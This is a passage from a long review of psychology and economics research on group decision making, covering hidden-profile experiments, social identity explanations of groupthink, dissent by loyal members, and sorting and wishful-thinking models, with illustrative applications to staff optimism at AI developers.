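*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the first experiment of this kind. Students at Miami University in Ohio read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. Candidates B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral.

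In some groups, every member received all of this information. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, with a different two for each member. In one version, each member also read all of B's good points but only one of his bad points, so that most people would start out favouring B. In another, two members read descriptions that favoured B and the other two read descriptions that favoured C. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

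| Information before the discussion | Groups that decided | Individuals who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18 | 67% | 83% |
| Partial, favouring B | 21 | 25% | 24% |
| Partial, split between B and C | 17 | 21% | 12% |

Overall, 18% of the groups with partial information chose A, which is worse than picking one of the three candidates at random. Where the descriptions favoured B, discussion raised B's support from 61% of individuals to 75%. All seven groups with partial information that chose A happened to have at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

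Before and after talking, the students also wrote down what they remembered about the candidates. After talking, those in the groups with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, although they could have learned those from one another.

One weakness is that "best" meant only that A had the most good points. A third of the students who read everything still preferred someone else, perhaps because they cared more about some issues than others. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed most of this ambiguity by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying people for choosing the candidate with the best total. Preferences became much more uniform, but groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would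 have by guessing.

### What the meta-analyses add

In *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. In the 23 hidden-profile studies that recorded what groups talked about, groups discussed shared facts far more than unshared ones. The correlation between being shared and being discussed was 0.69, where zero would mean equal attention. They convert this to a gap of 1.38 standard deviations, although the usual formula gives about 1.9. Either figure is very large for psychology.

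Groups that exchanged more information also performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 across 43 studies. The correlation was higher (0.50) when researchers counted the unshared facts that members mentioned, and lower (0.32) when they measured how openly the team communicated in general. Most of these studies compared the group's decision with a correct or expert answer. In the eight that used objective results such as profits or simulation scores, the correlation was only 0.21, so better sharing may improve a team's decisions more than its results.

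In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies that used hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* reports that they found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the information. Such comparisons are usually ratios of odds. If this one is, groups that succeed 80% of the time with full information (odds of four to one) would succeed about a third of the time with a hidden profile (odds of one to two).

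Janis expected cohesion and similar backgrounds to damage discussion, but Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams that shared more information were slightly more cohesive (a correlation of 0.20) and that similar members shared more than dissimilar ones (0.22). These results don't rule out harm from either antecedent, because sharing may make teams closer rather than the other way round, and people with the same background may talk freely because they have little new to tell each other. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch conclude that teams share least when they have most to gain from it. In four studies, groups shared much more when more of their members could have found the right answer alone.

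### Why the unshared facts have so little effect

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. Suppose each member of the three-person group has a 0.4 probability of mentioning any given fact she knows, independently of the others. A shared fact then has a probability of 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, of coming up, compared with 0.4 for an unshared fact. On average the group will hear 3.1 of the four shared facts for B and 2.4 of the six unshared facts for A, so the discussion favors B even though nobody has slanted it or deliberately withheld anything.

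A careful listener would notice that she already knew everything people said about B, so she would count only the new facts for A. On average, she would hear 1.6 of the four facts for A that she lacked. With the two she already knew, she would have 3.6 facts for A and four for B, so B would still look slightly better.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, published in 2018, suggests that people are less careful than this and fail to discount facts they have merely heard repeated. If so, going over the shared facts again would make B look stronger each time. An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality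 of their decisions. This suggests that time spent on shared facts does little harm in itself, and that groups decide badly because they leave unshared facts out of the discussion.

Groups may also negotiate over their members' initial preferences instead of discussing the facts. Stasser and Titus's results are consistent with this. Of the 25 groups in which three people began with the same favourite and one disagreed, 24 chose the majority's candidate. But the majority could also have won by presenting more arguments, so the votes alone cannot distinguish negotiation from one-sided discussion.

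Both explanations assume that members would change their minds if all the facts came out. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this on people working alone in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Participants first received one group member's share of the information about some job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which the group had exchanged every fact. They had nobody to negotiate with, but across two experiments they hardly ever found the best candidate. They seem to have judged each fact partly by whether it fitted the preference they had already formed.

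People usually choose well when they get all the facts at the start. In a pretest for a similar task, 62 of 71 students with complete information picked the best candidate. The order in which people learn the facts therefore seems to matter a great deal, because evidence has less effect on someone who already has a favourite.

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's result also shows that pressure to agree can't be the whole explanation for poor decisions in these experiments, because the participants who read the record alone had nobody to agree with. Pressure may still have contributed when people met in groups. Experimenters have usually required hidden-profile groups to reach a unanimous decision, so some members may have given way to get the meeting finished. Kameda and Sugimori found that requiring unanimity can make decisions worse.

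This makes groupthink harder to diagnose from the record of a meeting. Minutes from a hidden-profile experiment would show at least two of Janis's seven defects, a poor search for information and selective handling of what the group knows. They might also show that everyone agreed quickly, but the agreement would be real rather than an illusion of unanimity, because no one had doubts to suppress. Interviewed privately, each member would be confident and give good reasons for their view. To find the problem, an investigator would have to compare what each member knew before the meeting.

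### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better when half the members started out favouring B and the other half C, because they would have to argue. Those groups did no better. But giving people different facts does not guarantee that they will prefer different candidates. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, report that at most 15 of 57 groups in the 1985 experiment had the intended pattern of preferences, so the experiment hardly tested the idea.

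In the researchers' own experiment, students in Munich chose a new airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three each had four good and six bad. Each student with partial information saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad points for each of the others. The researchers asked the students which candidate they preferred before putting them into groups of three, so they could directly control the amount of disagreement in each group.

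| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| All had complete information | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They were also less inclined to repeat shared facts and points in favour of their own preferences. In one group that agreed from the start, the members found that they all preferred the same candidate and made their choice without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

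Disagreement seemed to help even when every member of a group favored a wrong candidate. Two people who argue over the wrong candidates have to bring up more facts, including some about a candidate neither supports. The statistics fit this explanation, because once Schulz-Hardt and colleagues controlled for how much each group had said about the best candidate, disagreement made almost no further difference.

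But this is also the least certain of the main results. Only two of the 28 groups that agreed (7%) found the best candidate, compared with 26% of the groups that disagreed. If one more of the groups that agreed had done so, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Random guessing among four candidates would succeed 25% of the time, so when nobody was right at the start, disagreement raised groups from well below chance to about chance.

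There is firmer evidence that groups benefit from having one member who favours the best candidate. Groups with such a member chose the best candidate 62% of the time, even though that person knew no more than the others and could not prove the case alone. The researchers could not assign this role at random, because they had to use the few people who already preferred the best candidate. Those people may have been unusually good judges or persuasive speakers, which could account for some of the difference.

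The amount of disagreement mattered less. Groups whose three members all had different favourites did no better than groups in which two agreed and one dissented. One dissenter may therefore be enough on a committee, although a single dissenter among ten would face a much larger majority than in these groups of three.

### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

An organisation that can't find someone who disagrees can follow Janis's advice and appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. This may not work as well as real disagreement, because everyone knows that the advocate is playing a part.

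In 2001, the American psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that people who faced someone with a sincere minority view came up with more and better solutions to a problem than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. One plausible reason is that people have to answer a sincere dissenter, who may be right, but can hear out a devil's advocate without changing course. However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues class this study with research on how dissent affects individuals' thinking, and warn that such effects may not carry over to a real group discussion.

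Even so, in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. The teams with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to identify from the facts, which is when a group most needs help.

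The results for sincere and role-played dissent are therefore compatible. Role-played dissent seems to work better than no dissent, but sincere dissent probably works better still. Some of the benefit of a devil's advocate may also come from giving the meeting a structure. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups with structured discussions shared more information, with a correlation of 0.41 across 13 studies. The structure could be as simple as telling members to go through all the information before deciding.

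In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared unstructured discussion with an advocacy procedure, which brought out more of both the shared and the unshared facts. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that several experiments have made groups discuss more without improving their decisions. In their 2012 review, *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch argue that a group has to discuss and think about the information both intensively and with little bias. It is much easier for a chair to lengthen a discussion than to make people weigh a new fact fairly once they have a favourite.

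These findings suggest prioritizing remedies differently from Janis. If members' first preferences distort how they judge later facts, the most useful step may be to circulate everyone's information before the meeting, when no one has yet formed a view. Where that is impossible, it would help to choose members who already disagree.

### How far the results apply

Experimenters create hidden profiles deliberately, by scattering the facts that support the best option so that every member gets a misleading selection. Stasser and Titus describe other distributions in which each member's facts already point the right way, so even a careless discussion leads to a good choice. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what groups do when they face a hidden profile, but not of how often real groups face one. Hidden profiles may be rare where colleagues know mostly the same things, and are more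 likely where each specialist knows of one problem and everyone has read the same favourable summary.

Most of the tasks also have a right answer that the pooled facts reveal, which policy decisions seldom have. In Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students discussed a murder mystery after learning either that the evidence was enough to solve it or that it was not, on the reasoning that people search harder for overlooked clues if they think a solution exists. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's figures support this. In five studies, groups shared more when the task had a demonstrable answer, and the bias toward shared facts was stronger in tasks that called for a judgement (0.86, compared with 0.62). The higher figure comes from only four studies, but it suggests that the laboratory tasks may understate the problem for decisions with no clear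 answer.

The participants have mostly been students who did not know each other, although *Quality of group decisions by board members* (2021) used 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Familiarity, which Janis considered a danger, seems to help groups share information that only some members have. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when members held different clues. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Leana had also found that established groups withheld less information than randomly formed ones.

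Experimenters also usually take away the written information before the discussion, so people have to argue from memory. Someone is more likely to remember a fact that four people have read than a fact that only one has read. Officials and engineers can bring their documents to the meeting, which should reduce this part of the problem. Other features of working life, such as remote meetings, may make groups worse at sharing information. *Zooming in and Zoning out* compared classroom teams before and after the Covid-19 pandemic moved their meetings online, and found that teams solving a hidden profile remotely made worse decisions.

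In most of these experiments, everyone also wants the group to succeed. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real groups often have competing interests as well. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that more cooperative groups shared more information (a correlation of 0.57), although the correlation varied widely between studies. Someone who competes with colleagues for money or promotion may deliberately withhold a useful fact, as Richard Bissell may have done with his aides' doubts about overthrowing Castro. An organisation may also forbid people to share what they know, in which case even a frank, well-run meeting cannot uncover a hidden profile.

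## Experiments on group identity and dissent

Most people in hidden-profile experiments have no stake in their group and never have to defend its choice. Janis wrote about people with a large stake, such as a president's inner circle, and some psychologists think the early experiments on cohesion failed because their participants had no such stake. They base their explanation on social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. They argue that members decide badly because they are protecting a flattering picture of the group, and that friendship and fear of a quarrel matter much less.

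### The social identity account

The idea of social identity comes largely from the psychologist Henri Tajfel. When people think of themselves as members of a group, they take praise or blame for the group personally, so they want it to compare well with other groups. They also start to see themselves as typical members, which makes them more willing to follow the group's norms. They can identify with the group without liking its other members, as when a soldier is proud of his regiment but dislikes most of the people in his barracks.

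Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) used this idea to reinterpret groupthink in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. Members must first think of themselves as a group, which gives them an image to protect, and then face a collective threat to that image. Several of Janis's symptoms look like ways to defend it. For example, rationalisation and the illusion of invulnerability make the group look good, while stereotypes make outsiders look bad.

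This account fits Nixon's aides, who often disliked each other but badly wanted to belong. It could also explain why Flowers found no effect of cohesion, since three acquaintances may still think of themselves as individuals. Leana's students had worked together for a semester and probably felt like a group, but the layoff problem she gave them didn't threaten their reputation.

### Group names and the threat of a humiliating video

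In their first experiment, Turner and colleagues divided 180 students into 60 groups of three. They gave half the groups a name, such as Barracuda or Rattler, which the members wore on tags. These groups also spent five minutes listing what their members had in common. The other groups had no name and spent the five minutes listing how their members differed.

The researchers told half the groups of each type that they were being filmed, and that training classes on campus and in companies would watch the tapes of groups that worked badly. They added that the task was good at exposing people who wrongly think they make good decisions. The other groups saw no camera and were told they were trying out a new problem.

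Every group then discussed an assembly line where work kept piling up in front of Joe, an ageing worker with limited abilities. Raters scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1, because the written case ruled it out. Rotating the workers every hour, so that work never piled up, scored 7. Groups that consider few options tend to settle on removing Joe from his station, which scored 3. The researchers wanted a tempting but mediocre answer to stand in for the solution that a directive leader would promote.

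| Average quality of solution | Named groups that listed similarities | Unnamed groups that listed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a video | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| No threat | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Groups made poor decisions when they were both cohesive and under threat, but neither condition alone made decisions worse. This result was important for the theory because earlier experimenters had combined several of Janis's antecedents without making decisions worse.

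However, the groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly. If each antecedent made groupthink worse, they should have done best. Turner and colleagues explained the low score with a suggestion Janis had made elsewhere, that members of groups without close ties may bargain with one another instead of solving the problem. That may be right, but then half of the pattern needs an explanation from outside the theory. The difference between the named groups with and without a threat (2.4 against 3.4) was also not statistically significant. The experiment had no neutral groups either, so listing differences may have prepared the unnamed groups to disagree, which would have helped them when a threat made them take the task seriously.

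The researchers may not have created the conditions they intended. After the discussion, members of the named groups did not rate their groups as more cohesive than members of the other groups rated theirs. In a second experiment, 72 students went through the same introductions and answered questions immediately, without solving a problem. The named groups reported more cohesion on two established scales, scoring 17.6 against 15.2 out of 21 on one and 29.1 against 26.5 out of 36 on the other. So the names and the list of similarities created some attachment, but it was modest and may not have lasted through the discussion.

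The ratings of threat are also puzzling, because the two types of group that made the worst decisions reported the most tension, even though one of them had faced no threat. Members gave these ratings after the discussion, so an unsatisfying discussion may have made them tense.

### An excuse for failure

In the third experiment, Turner and colleagues gave all 41 groups a name and had them list their similarities. Only some of the groups faced the threat of the video. This time, the researchers promised to black out the members' faces on the tape so that nobody would recognise them as individuals.

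A third set of groups faced the same threat but also had an excuse for doing badly. Synthesiser music played while they worked, and the experimenter told them that it would probably distract them and harm their performance. A sign visible to the camera said that distracting music was playing. In a pretest with 40 groups, the music had not affected performance.

Groups under threat with no excuse averaged 2.2, while groups with no threat and groups with both a threat and an excuse averaged 3.7. Turner and colleagues explained this by self-handicapping, in which people who doubt their ability create or claim an obstacle they can blame if they fail. Failing after a half-hearted effort is less embarrassing than failing after a real one. In their account, the groups with an excuse had no need to handicap themselves because they could already blame the music.

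Esser thought instead that the excuse gave members a less harmful way to cope with stress, which would fit Janis's original theory. If so, groups with an excuse should have felt calmer than the other threatened groups. But they felt at least as uneasy (15.4 against 14.7 on an index of discomfort, compared with 11.2 for groups with no threat). This favours the identity account, although a questionnaire at the end of a discussion is a crude measure of how people felt during it.

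The experiment does not establish that members were protecting the group's image. Every group was cohesive, so the excuse might have helped threatened strangers just as much. An earlier study had found the same pattern in people solving anagrams alone, who did worse after a blow to their self-esteem unless they could blame background music. The students may therefore have been protecting themselves as individuals. Their faces were hidden, but their two partners could still see how they did.

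The evidence that an excuse makes a difference is also weaker than the averages suggest. Turner and colleagues found a significant difference when they compared the threatened groups with the other two sets combined. Their figures imply that scores typically varied by about two points between groups in the same condition. If so, directly comparing threatened groups with and without an excuse would give a difference that chance would produce about 7% of the time, just short of statistical significance. The evidence that threat harms cohesive groups is stronger because it comes from two experiments. Pooling them gives an effect of about 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, which chance would produce less than 2% of the time.

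### Poor decisions with few symptoms

In the first experiment, members of the named groups felt less uncomfortable about raising points that others would dislike (1.6 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale), whether or not they faced a threat. They also thought their solution was less risky. So cohesion encouraged overconfidence, as Janis expected, but reduced self-censorship.

Threat had mixed effects too. Threatened members had more favourable thoughts about their group's solution, which looks like rationalisation, but they were less likely to say they had stopped searching once they found an acceptable answer. In the third experiment, threatened groups took about 26 minutes to decide, compared with 20 for groups with no threat. The longer discussions do not fit Janis's description of groups that agree too soon.

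Threat and cohesion hardly changed the other measures, and had no effect on how many options or objectives members listed, how many facts they remembered or how much more information they wanted. The groups made the poor decisions that Janis predicted, but did not show most of the symptoms and defects that he thought caused them.

Turner and colleagues suggested that members protecting their group's image may not admit, or even notice, faults in how the group worked. That is plausible, but it makes the identity account as hard to test with questionnaires as Janis's theory. Researchers would need recordings of the discussions to find out what the threatened groups did wrong.

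### Friendship, identification and failing projects

In 1998, the psychologists Michael Hogg and Sarah Hains tried to separate the effects of friendship from those of identifying with the group. They studied four-person discussion groups, some made up of friends, under conditions that should encourage groupthink. Symptoms of groupthink were related to how strongly members identified with the group and how much they liked each other as fellow members. Personal friendship was not related to them in the same way, which could explain why experimenters who brought friends together usually found little effect. But, as with Callaway and Esser's second analysis, an agreeable discussion may have made members feel like a group, rather than feeling like a group making the discussion agreeable.

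In *Sticking to our guns*, Haslam, Jetten and colleagues (2006) assigned people to think of themselves either as group members or as individuals, which gives better evidence of causation. In two experiments, participants followed an organisation's project through three phases as its difficulties grew. Those who thought of themselves as group members stayed committed to the project and kept funding it, while those who thought of themselves as individuals lost faith in it and reduced its funding.

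Identification therefore seems to have affected what people believed as well as what they did. But persistence is not always a mistake, since many successful projects go through bad periods. To show that identification distorts judgement, researchers would also need to test a project that deserves more money and see whether people who think as individuals abandon it too early.

Thompson, Kray and colleagues (1998) found that how authorities treat a group also matters. They compared groups of friends with groups of non-friends, and arranged for relevant authorities to show respect to only some of the groups. The groups of friends that received little respect were the most likely to commit further to a losing course of action. Disrespect threatens a group's image, so this result resembles the combined effect of cohesion and threat in Turner and colleagues' experiment. However, the cohesion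 here came from friendship, which Hogg and Hains found less important. Friends often also see themselves as a group, so friendship and group identity may be hard to separate outside an experiment.

### Loyal members who speak up

The psychologist Dominic Packer has found that strong identification with a group, which the results so far make look dangerous, can also lead people to dissent. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), he distinguished dissent, in which a member challenges a norm in order to change it, from disengagement, in which she breaks it because she is distancing herself from the group. Strongly identified members usually conform more than others, but Packer predicted that they would dissent if they thought a norm was harming the group, because they care enough about it to risk ridicule or rejection. Members who care less can avoid that risk by keeping quiet.

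In Packer's 2009 study, *Avoiding Groupthink*, students who identified strongly with their group and privately thought it had a problem were willing to say so publicly, whether or not they expected the others to agree. Students who had the same concern but identified weakly with the group stayed silent. This is almost the reverse of the popular idea of groupthink, in which the most loyal members are the least likely to object.

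Packer describes his method in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (2010). Students believe they are joining an online chat room with three others from their university to discuss a norm such as heavy drinking, but the others do not exist and the computer displays prepared messages in favour of drinking. Each student rates their own concern about alcohol, believing that the others can see the answer, and then replies to one of the messages. In a version with 33 students at Ohio State University, about a third disagreed with the message they answered. Identification with the group did not by itself affect whether students disagreed, as Packer expected, because he predicts an effect only among people who think the norm is harmful.

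Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, found that students who identified strongly with their group were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could hurt the group, but not after thinking about how it could hurt individuals. Packer's 2010 paper on personality gives figures for a larger sample that includes some of the same students. He told 145 students at the University of Toronto either that 84% of their fellow students had a fairly positive attitude to plagiarism or that 84% favoured limits on free speech on campus. Each student then wrote down ways this attitude could harm either the university as a whole or individuals within it, and rated their willingness to oppose it, for example by giving a speech or writing to the student newspaper.

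Among those who had considered harm to the university, willingness to dissent rose with identification, by about 0.3 points for each extra point, with both measured on six-point scales. Among those who had considered harm to individuals, the relationship was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance. Saying that one would give a speech is much easier than giving one, and Packer notes that a fairly anonymous chat room makes it easier to disagree.

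Students who were both conscientious and open to new ideas were also more willing to object, regardless of which harm they had considered or how strongly they identified with the university. A group that wants to hear about harm to individuals may need such people, because identifying more strongly with the university did not make the students in Packer's experiments more likely to raise it.

Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, looked for a similar pattern in a working institution by surveying 455 cadets at a South Korean military academy, along with their supervisors. Cadets who identified more strongly with the academy offered more suggestions and concerns, even after controlling for their relationships with leaders and how supported they felt. Speaking up was associated with better performance ratings only among strongly identified cadets, so supervisors may give more credit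 to criticism from people whose loyalty they trust. But the academy encourages cadets to speak up, and a survey cannot rule out that cadets became more attached to the academy because it listened to them.

### Reconciling the two sets of findings

Turner and colleagues measured the quality of a group's decision, while Packer measured whether an individual objected, and the two don't always go together. In Turner and colleagues' first experiment, the named groups felt freer to raise unwelcome points, as Packer would expect, but they still chose poor solutions under threat. Even members who speak freely can fail to mention a problem that none of them wants to see.

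Packer's condition allows for this, because loyal members object only if they think something is harming the group. In their experiments, Packer and Chasteen asked students to list the harms, so the students did not have to notice them unprompted. A wish to protect the group's image would do most damage when members have to notice harms for themselves. The 2009 study is harder to explain this way because it used people's own concerns, and Packer thinks identification may even make members more alert to problems. *To dissent and protect* also reports in its full title that stronger identification increases willingness to dissent when a group's norms evoke "collective angst", which counts against any simple rule that loyal members stop criticising when they feel the group is in danger.

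Who caused the problem may matter more. Loyalty may make it easier to criticise other members' behaviour but harder to criticise one's own performance. A student who complains about heavy drinking at her university is criticising other people and standing up for what she thinks the university should be, whereas a member of a threatened problem-solving group would have to admit that she and her partners were doing badly.

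The audience probably matters too. Packer's chat rooms contained only fellow students, but in Turner and colleagues' experiment the threat was that outsiders would watch the tape. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that members who criticised their group to outsiders aroused more negative feelings, and were thought to do more damage, than members who kept the criticism inside. Packer's later work found that strongly identified members criticise their group less when a rival group is involved.

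Ashokkumar and colleagues (2019) found that loyalty led some members of a political party to protect its reputation at the expense of honesty. When wrongdoing by a fellow member was still private, those who felt responsible for the party were reluctant to report it publicly. Those who felt most at one with the party were even willing to consider tampering with evidence.

Loyal members may therefore be the best at criticising a group internally but the worst at reporting its problems to outsiders. This would fit Janis's description of the "domesticated" doubter, who criticises the group only from inside. It is a plausible way to combine the findings, but they come from different tasks and measures, so it needs a direct test. One experiment could give a single member evidence that the group's plan was failing, then vary how strongly members identified with the group and whether outsiders would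 learn of the failure. Until then, we cannot tell from a former employee's remark that an AI developer became part of her identity whether that identification made her defend the company or criticise it.

### How much of Janis's theory survives

The identity account keeps Janis's claim that closeness and threat can combine to make a group decide badly. It also keeps his idea that members are defending themselves against something painful, but is more specific about the threat. Janis defined threat partly as a possible loss of self-esteem, which the invented crises in most earlier experiments were unlikely to cause.

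In this account, the tie that matters is identification with the group rather than friendliness, and members are motivated by the wish to preserve a good image of the group rather than by fear of disunity. Self-censorship is no longer central, because cohesive groups in these experiments reported less of it. Esser found this the most persuasive attempt to distinguish types of cohesion, and thought earlier studies might have failed because participants did not see themselves as a group.

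The account also implies different remedies. Turner and colleagues warn that a second-chance meeting, an outside expert or a devil's advocate may make members more defensive if they see it as an attack on the group. In *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink* (1994), Turner and Pratkanis recommend both reducing the pressure to protect the group's identity and encouraging intellectual disagreement.

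Turner and Pratkanis (2014) later tested part of this advice in *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion*. They gave cohesive groups of three a complex problem, with or without a threat and with or without strategies for discussing the problem. Threatened groups made the worst decisions without the strategies and the best decisions with them. Threat may therefore increase effort, which helps if a group has a good way to use it.

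This is the third experiment in which threat harmed cohesive groups, but the same two researchers led all three. The first and third experiments in 1992 used 303 students, but each group made one decision, so there are only 101 results, or about 14 or 15 in each condition. Cohesion created with a name tag and a five-minute list is also open to the objection that student groups lack the long-standing ties in Janis's cases. Real loyalty could make the effect of threat much stronger, but it could also give members more reason to speak up.

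## Explanations of shared optimism without pressure to agree

Janis thought that members of a close group want harmony, and the psychologists who study social identity think members want to protect the group's image. But a group can be uniformly optimistic even if its members want neither. They may have been optimistic before they joined. They may each find bad news too unpleasant to think about. Past successes may have made them overconfident, or they may have settled on one approach before testing the others. An observer who saw only the agreement could mistake any of these for groupthink, and would need further evidence to tell them apart.

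### Sorting

Sorting happens when people who already share a belief join an organisation and stay, while others stay away or leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the standard account in 1987. He described a cycle with three steps (Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), managers hire people who resemble those already there (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Each step narrows the range of people, so colleagues can end up very alike even if nobody has tried to change anyone's mind.

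Suppose outsiders' confidence that alignment is solvable is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and only people above 60% are willing to work for an AI developer. The staff's confidence will then run from 60% to 100%, with an average of 80%. The average outside will stay at about 50%, because the companies hire only a tiny share of those willing to join. Staff will also seem more unanimous than outsiders, since their answers will have a standard deviation of about 12 points instead of 29. A survey would show a large gap in optimism even if no one had influenced anyone else's views.

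A sharp cut-off at 60% exaggerates the effect. If the chance of joining instead rose in proportion to confidence, so that someone at 80% was twice as likely to join as someone at 40%, the staff would average 67%. Mild sorting can therefore produce an optimistic workforce whose answers are nearly as spread out as the outsiders' (24 points against 29).

Departures can also hide the effect of bad news. Suppose a discouraging result lowers the confidence of everyone in the first example by 10 points, so that staff now range from 50% to 90% and average 70%. If everyone below 60% resigns, the company loses a quarter of its staff, and those who remain average 75%. A survey of the remaining staff would show a fall of 5 points instead of 10.

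Sorting can make a company's staff more optimistic than outsiders whether or not the staff are right. If the outsiders' average of 50% is correct, the staff are 30 points too confident. This could happen without any of them reasoning badly, because the company has ended up with people whose errors lean towards optimism. But if the people who know most about the subject are also more confident, the staff could be better judges than the public.

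Most tests of Schneider's account concern personality rather than beliefs. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. With so many managers, even a slight resemblance would be statistically significant, so significance alone is little evidence that the tendency is strong. The comparison also can't show where the resemblance came from. Rossetti (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, describes two routes: people move towards work that matches their traits, and the demands of the work then shape them.

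Studies of the separate steps have given Schneider's theory less support. In *Do People Make the Place*, people received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. If attraction works as he described, those who chose one organisation should have had noticeably different needs from those who chose the other, but they differed only in their need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between personality similarity and leaving the organisation.

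The evidence is stronger for values than for personality, since people who do not share their organisation's values seem more likely to leave. Faith in a company's mission is probably closer to a value than to a personality trait, so the weak results for personality may not matter much here. Still, it is a stretch to apply findings about values in general to a belief about whether a technical problem is solvable.

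To separate sorting from groupthink, researchers would need to know what people believed before they joined. If sorting explains the optimism, new staff should be about as optimistic on their first day as they are two years later. Under groupthink, their views should move towards the group's after they join, or they should at least sound more optimistic in meetings than in private. Researchers would need to follow the same individuals, since average optimism can rise with length of service just because doubters leave. Interviews with people who turned down offers would also help.

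Both explanations could be true of the same group. Janis listed similar backgrounds and ideology among the conditions that make groupthink more likely, so sorting could fill a team with like-minded people whose views then become more extreme through groupthink.

### Wishful thinking that spreads

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion because the reasoner wants it to be true. People can do this alone, so a company could be full of people who had each become wishful thinkers independently. The economist Roland Bénabou showed that wishful thinking can also spread through a group whose members never try to persuade each other.

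Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets*, set out a mathematical model of people working on a joint project. He uses "groupthink" more loosely than Janis did, because nobody in the model wants to agree with anyone. The model has three stages:

1. Everyone receives the same news about the project, which may be good or bad. A person who receives bad news can either accept it or deny it, which means persuading herself that the news was good.
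2. Each person decides whether to put effort into the project, which has a cost. While she waits for the result, she enjoys or dreads what she expects to happen.
3. The project succeeds or fails, and everyone receives a payoff.

The payoff to each person is

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)E]

Here θ is the value of the project, which is higher after good news than after bad. The person's effort, e, is 1 if she works on the project and 0 if she doesn't, and E is her colleagues' average effort. The weight on her own effort is α. If α is 0.2, her colleagues' decisions together matter four times as much to her as her own.

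Her feelings while she waits are worth s times the payoff she expects. These feelings are her only reason to deny bad news, since false hope is pleasant until the result arrives. But denial may lead her to put effort into a project she ought to abandon. In the main version of the model, she knows that she tends to filter out bad news, so she does not fully trust her own cheerful memory.

Bénabou's main result depends on whether continuing with the project after bad news is useful or harmful. If it is still useful, as when a bank issues ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, colleagues who ignore the news benefit everyone by continuing to work. This makes the news less frightening and easier to accept, so one person's denial makes others more realistic.

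If continuing is harmful, every colleague who ignores the bad news adds to everyone's losses. The more people deny the truth, the more painful it becomes, so each person has more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Take a team of ten people with α at 0.2. The project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and good news has a probability of 0.8. Effort costs 1, feelings are worth a quarter of the expected payoff, and denial itself costs nothing. The news is bad. One member's total payoff depends on what she does and on what her colleagues do:

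| | Her colleagues accept the news | Her colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If everyone accepts the news, they all stop work and nobody gains or loses. If she alone denies it, she loses 1 through effort and eventually another 2 (0.2 × 10), but gains 2.5 from hope while she waits, for a total of −0.5.

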